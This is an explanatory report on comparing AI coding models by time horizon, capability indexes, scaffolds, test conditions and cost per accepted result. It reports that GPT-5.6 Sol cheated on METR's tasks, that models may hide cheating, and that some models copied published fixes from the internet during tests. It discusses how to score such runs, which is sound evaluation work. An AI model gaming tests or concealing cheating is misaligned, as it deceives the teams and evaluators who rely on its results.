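With 99% success per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. With 99.5%, the task can be 138 steps long. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so each doubling of the horizon would mean that the error rate had halved. But a constant success rate per step would also put the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, while METR's measurements put it at a quarter or less, so the real process must be more complicated.

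*The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects that some kinds of difficulty, such as that of discovering the laws of electromagnetism, can't be sensibly expressed in hours. This is a strong objection to using the time horizon to measure general intelligence, but it matters much less for well-specified software jobs, where the work is familiar and people can estimate how long it takes.

A team cannot tell from a time horizon which jobs it can safely hand over to AI. METR (2026) warns that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because mistakes are costly or hard to detect.

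Lewis prefers economic measures because a dollar has a clear meaning, but a clear unit doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion about acceleration. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. Combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, which could happen even if neither company grew faster than before.

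### How the three kinds of metric compare

| | Time horizon | Benchmark score | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Human working time of tasks completed at a stated success rate | Share of one set of tasks passed | Position relative to other models |
| Equal steps | In human time, perhaps not in ability | No | Only if the assumed curve is right |
| Cost of adding tasks | High: timing two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks could cost over $1 million | Moderate: each task needs a reliable scorer | Low: published scores are enough if some models took both old and new tests |
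| Lifetime | Just over three months from TH1.1's release to METR's warning about readings above 16 hours | About ten months from 25% to 90% at SWE-bench Pro's pace | Open-ended, while harder benchmarks keep appearing |
| Comparability over years | Good within one suite, but GPT-5's horizon rose 56% on a new one | Poor once the tasks change | Good within one edition |
| Sensitivity to the tasks included | Removing 34 public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40% | A standard error of about 6 points with 66 tasks | A different mix of benchmarks can reverse the order of close rivals |

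An index is the easiest of the three metrics to keep using as AI improves, but its points have no real-world meaning on their own. The obvious remedy is to convert them into hours of task length.

### Converting index points into hours

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, describes a common rule of thumb. Among the models that METR tested, about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon. If a model with an ECI of E₀ has an 80% horizon of h₀, the rule predicts that a model with an ECI of E has a horizon of

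h = h₀ × 2^((E − E₀) / 5)

Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 in June 2024, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. At a round 15 points a year, the horizon doubles three times a year, or once every four months. This is close to the rates that people have calculated from METR's task results:

| Method | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion at 15 points a year | 80% | 4.0 months |
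| METR's logistic curve, models from March 2023 to December 2025 | 50% and 80% | 121 days (4.0 months) |
| Flexible curve, same models | 50% | 130 days (4.3 months) |
| Flexible curve, same models | 80% | 111 days (3.6 months) |
| TH2 | 50% | 3.6 months (2.1 to 4.9) |

The three middle rows come from guyko81's *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*. The only assumption behind the flexible curve is that the success rate never rises as tasks get longer. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, puts growth on TH1.1 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

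The agreement is weak evidence that the two metrics are related. If an index rises 15 points a year and the horizon doubles three times a year, dividing one by the other gives five points per doubling, even if the two are unrelated. Using that five to predict a four-month doubling time for the same period reverses the division. A better test would check whether models with unusually high ECI scores for their release date also have unusually long horizons.

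The conversion is also too crude for choosing between coding models. Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 on the ECI converts to a horizon 32% longer. But Fable 5.1 leads by three points on SWE-ECI, and if SWE-ECI points were the same size as ECI points, its horizon would be 52% longer than Astra's. Even a single model's index value is uncertain. Epoch gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet an ECI of 134.3, with a range of 129.9 to 138.7, and the top of that range converts to a horizon 3.4 times as long as the bottom.

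Extrapolation makes these problems worse. Naam recounts that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, it is about one doubling beyond Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and it roughly agrees with the press account of TH2. If it is an 80% horizon, it is about three doublings, or 15 index points, beyond Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 4 hours.

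Small changes in the assumptions have large effects over a 15-point gain. Starting from 4 hours, that gain gives 54 hours if a doubling takes four points, 32 hours if it takes five, and 23 hours if it takes six. The starting point is also uncertain. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged in May that the 80% horizons of companies' best internal models were 3 to 4 hours. Starting from 3 hours, with six points per doubling, the same gain gives 17 hours.

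There is also little reason to expect the conversion rate to hold outside the measured range. A model can gain index points by solving harder maths problems without being tested on a week-long job. The data near the top of the range are poor too, since METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on TH1.1 tasks longer than eight hours. Naam adds that company data show much shorter horizons on real research work.

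### Has Anthropic's progress doubled in speed?

Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI, includes models it has not released. METR staff examined this and other internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Their report, published on 5 November, estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before.

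This claim assumes that every AECI point represents the same amount of improvement. If Anthropic's real pace had stayed constant, each recent point would have to represent only 53% as much improvement as an earlier one (1 / 1.9), or 67% at the bottom of the interval. Lewis's finding about steeper benchmarks suggests that distortions of this size are possible, but it concerns a different index and mostly an earlier change. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though its researchers would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That wider range is better to quote. Thomas notes in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles* that the estimate can also fall outside the published interval, depending on the method.

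Outsiders can't settle the matter by refitting the index, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. They can still examine whether progress sped up or jumped once. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the trend.

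Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models' results alone could be explained by a jump at Mythos with no change in pace afterwards, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training runs finished between July and October. The estimate Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9.

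A jump and a faster slope could both be real. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. The ratio was 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research. dprkay guesses that progress is now about twice as fast, but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026, and adds that the whole pattern could be noise because the error bars are large. If benchmark makers keep adjusting difficulty to the latest models, an index may tend towards straight lines, which would hide some real acceleration.

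Naam attributes much of the publicly visible acceleration to Anthropic catching up with the industry's leaders. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually low, which would inflate the ratio. The public ECI is consistent with this, as the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 166 for Astra in September 2026, still about 15 points a year. If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its pace should fall back towards that rate now that it is near the front. If its research has instead lastingly sped up, the best public score should rise faster as Anthropic releases its internal models.

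The causes are even less certain than the size of the change. According to Infobae, METR has made a very uncertain estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, but other inputs may have. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in its report mentioned hiring as a leading factor, and Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

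## Running the models under equal conditions

Whichever metric a team chooses, the scaffold, the reasoning effort (how much the model computes before it answers), time and spending limits, internet access and safeguards can all change a model's score. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports each score for a "system", meaning a model, an effort setting and a scaffold together. If two systems differ in all three, the gap between their scores doesn't show which model is better.

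### One scaffold for all, or each model at its best

A tester can make the comparison fair by running every model in the same scaffold. This shows the effect of changing only the model, which a team with its own scaffold needs to know. The tester can instead run each model in the best form available to users, usually its developer's scaffold with the recommended settings. This shows which complete product does the job best, which matters more to a team that will buy the whole product.

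The two designs can give very different scores. ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. In this benchmark, the agent plays unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games and has to work out the rules, so it is not a software test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the lower score comes from a minimal scaffold that is the same for every developer's models and lets the model remember only the notes it selects to keep. The higher score comes from a scaffold that uses OpenAI's own memory features, which keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations (compaction).

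| Reasoning effort | Common scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in the common scaffold and by about 3 in the other, where there is little room to improve. Testers therefore can't assume that the effect of effort measured in one scaffold holds in another.

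The most widely shared comparison put Astra at 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only Sol's score came from the common scaffold. When both models use that scaffold, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92.

OpenAI had already objected to the common scaffold in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. Retaining the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but its argument is sound for anyone choosing a product. It trains its models to keep their reasoning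 and deploys them that way, so few of its customers would use the version that scored 13.3%.

A common scaffold isn't neutral, because some models suit it better than others. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's runs lost as much as 29 points in another. But if each model is tested at its best instead, the results depend on how much care the tester takes with each one. Liu and Han also describe a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A tester who had stopped at the minimal connection would have wrongly blamed the scaffold or the model for the low score.

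METR takes the second approach, and its candidates for each model include both simple scaffolds and products such as Claude Code and Codex. It chooses among them on separate tasks, which keeps lucky runs from inflating the test score. Suppose three scaffolds are equally good and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the lowest figure Liu and Han cite for SWE-bench Verified. The highest of their three scores will, on average, be 1.3 points above their true level by luck (0.85 × 1.5). If the tester tries three scaffolds on the test tasks for one model and only one for its rival, the first model gets a spurious lead averaging 1.3 points.

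### How much the scaffold matters on software tasks

Older results suggest that the scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified at 52.8% in a minimal scaffold, 63.2% in one with more tools and 63.7% in Anthropic's own. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher in xAI's scaffold than in a public one. The same paper notes that six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other on SWE-bench Pro in a common scaffold. A swing of 10 points could move the last of those six to first. However, many such figures come from single runs by different testers, so they mix the effect of the scaffold with chance and other differences in settings.

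Liu and Han ran seven models through three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. They also reran models with nothing changed, to separate the scaffold's effect from chance. A typical rerun changed 13% of outcomes on the 45 hardest tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was best for every model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode.

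The exceptions were large and went in opposite directions, and nobody could have predicted either from OpenCode's average. On the easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The likely cause is a cap on the length of each response. When a response hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. OpenCode lost 33 attempts this way. With a higher cap, 99 of 146 attempts at the affected tasks passed in OpenCode, up from 86, though a gain of this size could be chance. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

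Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern on the 642-task version of SWE-bench Pro, for which they repaired 391 of the original tasks. They ran each of three openly available models in three scaffolds. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Inkling scored 84.1% in its worst scaffold and 91.6% in its best, so the choice of scaffold could determine whether it ranks below or above Claude Haiku 5.5, which scored 87.2% in mini-SWE-agent.

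A scaffold can also change how a model fails. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds. By their classification, though, runs in one scaffold ended in a plausible but wrong solution on 6 tasks with one model and 8 with the second, while runs in the other two scaffolds never did. A team that reviews every result by hand might reasonably prefer an agent that gives up to one that submits a plausible but wrong solution.

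For current models on this kind of work, the scaffold usually changes the score by a few points. That is small compared with the ARC-AGI-3 result, but as large as many leads at the top of a leaderboard. For example, Artificial Analysis' two scores for Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 differ by three points. The effect may be larger on long projects, where the agent must remember what it did hours earlier. Liu and Han's study provides little evidence about these, because only three of its SWE-bench tasks are labeled as taking more than four hours.

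The time horizon can also shift with the evaluation system. When METR moved from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, it ran five models on the same tasks in both.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
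| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

METR compared the success rates task by task and found significant differences for two models, GPT-4o and o3, which both did better in Vivaria. It suspects that the models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. The five models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between their time horizons changed. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 30% longer than o3's in Vivaria and more than twice as long in Inspect.

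Much of this may be noise. Sonnet 4.5's change was one of the largest in the table, but it was not statistically significant. When METR ran three of the models on the newer TH1.1 tasks, the two systems gave similar results, with o3 at 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. Still, a difference of a third is too small to rank two models by if their horizons were measured in different evaluation systems.

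### Effort, limits and internet access

Developers use the same names for effort settings, but one company's "high" may use a different amount of computing from another's. Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 at "xhigh", Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at "high", and Kimi K3 at "max". On the 51 hardest tasks, Opus 5 solved 50, Fable 5.1 solved 47 and Astra solved 46. Fable 5.1 might have matched Opus 5 at a higher setting, and a three-task difference could be due to chance anyway. A tester can reasonably give each model its highest setting or the setting the team will use every day. Comparing models at equal cost is a separate test.

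The effect of turning reasoning off also varies between scaffolds. Liu and Han found that without reasoning, the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent and slightly higher in the other two scaffolds.

Time limits penalise slow models, and a model can be slow because its provider's servers are busy. Dan and colleagues allow 50 minutes per task and grade whatever code exists at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks but still passed 65 of them. The other 13 make up more than a third of its 33 failures, and it might have passed some of them with more time. But extra time doesn't always help. When Liu and Han gave OpenCode a longer limit with Qwen3.8-27B, every timeout disappeared, but the number of tasks passed changed by only one.

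Internet access can matter more than any of these conditions. In Liu and Han's first runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded the results and cut off the network. Dan and colleagues saw a leading model copy reference solutions on 351 tasks that it had passed. When they blocked the source, the model passed only 237 of those tasks, a loss of 114 passes, or 16 percentage points on the original 731-task benchmark. To prevent such copying, they blocked every connection except the one to the model itself and graded the submitted code in a clean copy of the environment, where changes the agent made outside that code had no effect.

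### Safeguards, fallbacks and versions

Two products can contain the same model and still score differently. Anthropic sells one model with different safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two should perform alike on ordinary programming, but one may refuse security tasks that the other completes. OpenAI likewise gave METR (2026) both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. A tester with access to both versions of a model must report which one produced each score.

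Counting refusals as failures can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A passes 60 of 100 tasks, fails 32 and refuses 8, while model B passes 63 and refuses none. B leads 63% to 60% on all the tasks, but A leads 65% to 63% on the tasks each model attempted. A team that will use the product with its safeguards on should count refusals as failures, because a refused task is still not done. Someone who wants to know which model is more capable should compare the two only on tasks that both attempted, because if each were scored on its own attempted tasks, a model that refused the hardest ones would look better than it is.

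A provider may also pass a blocked request to another model, called a fallback, and the score then reflects both models' work. Suppose safeguards block a tenth of the tasks. The main model would have solved 80% of these, and the fallback solves 50%. The overall score drops by 3 points, whereas refusals would have lowered it by 8. To interpret the result, a buyer needs to know how often the fallback answered and whether the version on sale will also use it.

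Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that AI companies have unreleased models stronger than anything the public can use. METR puts a model on its time-horizon chart only once the model is public, so the chart understates what the companies have. Unreleased models belong in an estimate of how fast a company is progressing, but not in a comparison meant to guide a purchase. Comparing one company's internal model with a rival's public one also gives the first company a head start. At 15 ECI points a year, a three-month head start is worth almost four points, twice Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on that index.

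Outsiders can't repeat tests on internal models, so the terms the tester worked under matter more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were weaker because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

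METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models on TH1.1, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. It ran the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI withdrew that model, but it used Vivaria, so even the TH1.1 results don't all come from one evaluation system. Model names can also become ambiguous. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, so "Astra" alone in a table could now refer to that model or to September's GPT-6 Astra.

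Scaffolds change even faster. Liu and Han cite a count of more than two releases a day for popular ones. Most updates probably make little difference to pass rates, since Opus 5, run in a year-old release of Claude Code, scored within one task of its usual result on the 45 hard tasks. But recording the version takes almost no effort, and without it nobody can trace a sudden drop in pass rate to an update.

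### Deciding how to score cheating

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1 in June 2026 and derived three different time horizons from the same data. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had run in ReAct, its simple scaffold. Its time horizon therefore depends on how METR scores the runs in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
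| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | |

Sol's ranking depends on the choice of rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that with a time horizon of 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. It would be far ahead of both at 270 hours.

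Excluding runs with cheating probably favours the model that cheats. Cheating helps a model most on tasks that it can't solve honestly, so dropping those runs removes many likely failures. In Sol's case, it also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. Counting cheating as failure has the opposite bias, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

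METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It believed that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend. An estimate of 11.3 hours fits that belief much better than one of 270 hours.

For software work, counting cheating runs as failures is the right default, because a team can't use code that passes its tests by deception and may not notice the problem until later. Choosing the rule before seeing any results matters most, since otherwise the tester can pick the rule that makes a given model win. Suppose Model A passes 60 of 100 tasks honestly and 20 by cheating, while Model B passes 70 honestly and never cheats. Model B wins by 70% to 60% if cheating counts as failure, but loses by 70% to 75% if the tester drops the cheating runs, and by 70% to 80% if those runs count as successes.

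The rule also depends on how well the tester detects cheating. If a model hides its cheating, those runs still count as passes, so every model's runs need the same review. METR believes that the prompts and the exact task wording also affect how often models cheat, so if a tester clarifies the instructions for one model, the tester must rerun the others with the new wording.

### What a published comparison must state

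*Position* (2026), a paper on the shortcomings of coding benchmarks, asks leaderboards to require the model, the scaffold version, a fingerprint of the test environment and the version of the dataset. Vats and Golev would add token use and response times. Even small conventions can differ. When the testing equipment broke down, Vats and Golev counted the attempt as a failure, while Liu and Han left it out of the total. A reader can judge whether two models ran under equal conditions only if the comparison states, for each of them:

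- the exact model version, the provider, the dates of the test, and whether the public could use that version;
- the scaffold and its version, how the tester chose it, and any changes made for that model;
- the reasoning effort, and any caps on the length of a response or on the conversation that the model can see;
- the tools available, and what the agent could reach on the internet;
- the limits on time, steps, tokens and spending, and how many attempts hit them;
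- the safeguards in force, the number of refusals and how they were scored, and how often a fallback model answered;
- the version of the benchmark and the number of tasks scored;
- the number of runs per task, how far the score moved when the tester repeated the test unchanged, and the treatment of equipment failures;
- the rule for cheating, the method of detecting it, and the number of runs affected;
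- who ran the test, and whether the developer could edit or block the results.

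## Comparing models that differ in cost

A test under equal conditions shows which of two models completes more tasks, but the better one may cost several times as much per attempt, so a team paying for the work has to weigh both score and cost. Price lists are a poor starting point because they give the price of text rather than the price of a completed task.

### Why price per token misleads

Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. An attempt at a task costs the price per token times the number of tokens used, and models differ in both. The list price of Claude Opus 5.5 is 20% lower than that of Opus 5, but Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* reports a 40% saving in running costs. If both figures hold for the same work, Opus 5.5 uses about a quarter fewer tokens, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. By contrast, The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 cost 30 to 40%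 more per task than Opus 4.6 at the same token price.

Counting tokens doesn't solve the problem either. When Artificial Analysis ran its Intelligence Index on three models from late 2025, the model that used the fewest tokens ran up the largest bill. The figures come from *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*:

| Model | Tokens used | Total cost | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48 million | $1,498 | $31 |
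| Gemini 3 Pro | 92 million | $1,201 | $13 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81 million | $859 | $11 |

The kind of token matters as well. A coding agent resends its record of the work at every step, and providers give a large discount on input that they have recently processed and stored (cached input). *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down agents' token use and spending at the list prices of Kimi K3:

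| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, low effort | 6.6% | 89.9% | 3.6% |
| Share of spending, low effort | 19.6% | 26.8% | 53.6% |
| Share of tokens, max effort | 3.1% | 94.4% | 2.5% |
| Share of spending, max effort | 12.3% | 37.6% | 50.0% |

These shares imply that a fresh input token costs 10 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 50 times as much. Opus 5's prices have the same ratios, at $0.50 per million cached tokens, $5 for fresh input and $25 for output.

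The bill therefore depends heavily on the cache. If a scaffold rewrote the beginning of the record at every step, the provider couldn't reuse the stored text and would charge the full input price. With the token shares above, the bill would be 3.4 times as high at low effort and 4.4 times as high at max effort. A cost per task measured in one scaffold may not hold in another, so testers should record what each attempt cost.

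### Scores at different levels of spending

Most models can also spend more or less on the same task, usually through the reasoning-effort setting. Here is a made-up example with two models at three settings each:

| Model and effort | Cost per attempt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| A, low | $1 | 40% |
| A, medium | $4 | 60% |
| A, high | $12 | 66% |
| B, low | $0.30 | 38% |
| B, medium | $1 | 50% |
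| B, high | $4 | 55% |

The simplest comparison is the **score at a fixed budget**, which suits a team with a firm spending limit. The ranking can change with the limit: B leads 50% to 40% at $1 per attempt, but A leads 60% to 55% at $4. A low limit also reduces scores on expensive tasks, where models were already weaker in METR's longer suite.

Limiting models' budgets can make a saturated test hard enough to measure them again. METR quotes the UK AI Security Institute as saying that it capped models at 2.5 million tokens in one analysis because they otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The budget can also grow with the task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, recalculated time horizons with spending on each task capped at between 1/4 and 1/32 of what a human would cost.

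The **cost at a fixed score** suits a team that knows how good the results must be. Completing half the tasks costs $1 with B and about $2 with A, assuming A's score rises evenly with each doubling of spending between its first two settings. Completing 60% costs $4 with A, but B has not reached that score at any price. This comparison can therefore miss a new model's main advantage. METR cites research by McFadyen and colleagues in which newer models improved mainly by completing more kinds of task more reliably, and less by doing the same tasks for less money.

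The **full curve** of score against spending shows both of these, and the point where extra money stops helping. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* plots performance against cost at each effort setting for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. The shape of the curve depends on the work. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, agents solved four of the five programming tasks close to 100% of the time in almost every condition, so higher effort could improve the results very little. The exception among those four was an astronomy-software task described only by its original issue report, which agents solved 47% of the time at low effort and 99% at high effort. With a structured specification instead, they solved it 99.6% of the time, so a clearer description can raise the solve rate about as much as a more expensive setting.

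A tester can draw such a curve by starting new runs with different budgets or by recording the score at several points in one long run. METR points out that the two methods can give different results, because an agent given a week may plan differently from one given a day.

The last form is the **set of models that no other model beats on both score and cost**, often called the Pareto frontier. In the example, it contains B at low and medium effort and A at medium and high effort. A at low effort drops out because B completes more tasks for the same $1, and B at high effort drops out because A completes more for the same $4. A team can ignore both, whatever its budget. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench at a lower cost per task, which would exclude Opus 4.8 from the frontier on that benchmark.

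Mixing models can also beat a single setting. Randomly sending half the tasks to A and half to B, both at medium effort, completes 55% for an average of $2.50, while B at high effort costs $4 for the same score.

Dividing an index value by a price is a mistake, because the index has an arbitrary zero. Suppose a model with an ECI of 166 costs $2 per task and a model at 162 costs $1. The first gets 83 points per dollar and the second 162. If Epoch AI had set the zero 160 points higher, the models would score 6 and 2, so the first would get 3 points per dollar and the second 2.

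### Cost per accepted result

To choose between two models on the frontier, a team has to estimate how much a failure costs. The simplest way is to add up all the spending needed to get one usable result.

Suppose an attempt costs c, checking its result costs k, and the attempt succeeds with probability p. After a failure the team tries again from the beginning. The expected number of attempts N is then one, plus N more if the first attempt fails:

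N = 1 + (1 − p)N, so N = 1 / p

Each attempt costs c + k, which gives

cost per accepted result = (c + k) / p

METR's survey of metrics attributes the version without checking to Erol and colleagues, who call it the cost-of-pass.

At medium effort, model A succeeds 60% of the time at $4 per attempt, and model B succeeds 50% of the time at $1. If checking is free, an accepted result costs $6.67 with A and $2.00 with B. If checking each attempt takes $30 of an engineer's time, the cost is $34 / 0.6 = $56.67 with A and $31 / 0.5 = $62.00 with B. Model B then costs more per accepted result because the engineer has to check more failed attempts.

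The two models cost the same when checking costs $14 per attempt, which is less than six minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour. For software that needs human review, it is therefore often worth paying several times as much per attempt for a higher success rate.

A's $5.33 advantage is fragile, though. It would disappear if A's true success rate were just under 55%, and a success rate measured on 66 tasks has a standard error of about six points. Before paying more for a model, a team should recalculate the cost at both ends of the confidence interval for each model's success rate.

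#### When retries don't help

The formula assumes that each retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. This is often false for real models, because repeated runs on the same task usually give the same result. In the extreme case, A always passes 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40. One attempt at all 100 tasks costs $3,400 including checking, or $56.67 per accepted result, as the formula predicts. But if the team allows up to three attempts per task, it spends another $2,720 on retries that never succeed, and the cost per accepted result rises to $102.

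A small trial with several runs per task shows whether retries are worthwhile. If they aren't, someone has to do the remaining tasks another way. When an engineer finishes every task that the model fails, at a cost of H each, the average cost per task is

c + k + (1 − p)H

If checking is free and H is $300, or two hours of work, A costs $124 per task and B costs $151. B is cheaper overall only if an engineer can finish a failed task for less than $30. METR's survey describes a similar calculation in GDPval, which adds the time and cost of expert review and human rework to the model's own time and cost.

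#### Undetected errors and waiting time

Checks miss some mistakes. Let m be the share of failed attempts that pass the check anyway, and L the loss from each, apart from the cost of doing the task again. Each attempt then carries an expected loss of (1 − p)mL, and the cost of a result that is actually correct becomes

(c + k + (1 − p)mL) / p

If the check misses a tenth of failures and each missed failure costs $500, a correct result costs $90 with A and $112 with B. A is now cheaper even when automated tests make checking free, at $40 compared with $52. About 6% of the results the team accepts from A would be wrong, compared with 9% from B. The miss rate may also differ between models, because some fail in more plausible ways than others. A team can estimate the miss rate by reviewing a sample of accepted results in depth.

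Delays also cost money. Suppose A takes an hour per attempt, B takes 20 minutes, and checking takes 12 minutes for either. The expected time to an accepted result is the time per attempt, including checking, divided by the success rate. That is two hours for A and 64 minutes for B. If checking costs $30 per attempt and catches every error, A costs $5.33 less per accepted result but takes 56 minutes longer. B is the better choice if an hour's delay costs the team more than about $6.

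Providers also sell speed directly. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 has a fast mode that runs 2.5 times as fast at twice the price. If A had such a mode, and the model's speed determined how long an attempt took, the expected time would fall from two hours to one and the cost would rise from $56.67 to $63.33. Running several attempts at once also saves time, but only if the team can reliably tell which ones succeeded.

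### METR's expenditure horizon

Cost per accepted result assumes that a result is either good enough or not. Some software work has no such line. A program can always be a little faster, and the question is how much money to give an agent before a person would make better use of it. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon for work of this kind. It takes four steps to measure:

1. Choose an optimisation problem with a numerical score, such as a program's running time.
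2. Estimate how much human labour costs for each further improvement.
3. Give the agent a large budget and record its best confirmed score against its total spending, including the computers it uses for experiments.
4. Find the largest budget at which the agent improves the score at least as much as people would with the same money.

If s_A(x) is the agent's improvement after spending x and s_H(x) is the human improvement, the horizon is the largest x for which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x). The curves cross because today's agents find easy improvements cheaply and then stall, while people keep finding new ones.

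METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 successive records. METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken 142 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also used a language model's estimates for all the recent records, scaling them up after comparing them with the contributors' answers. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

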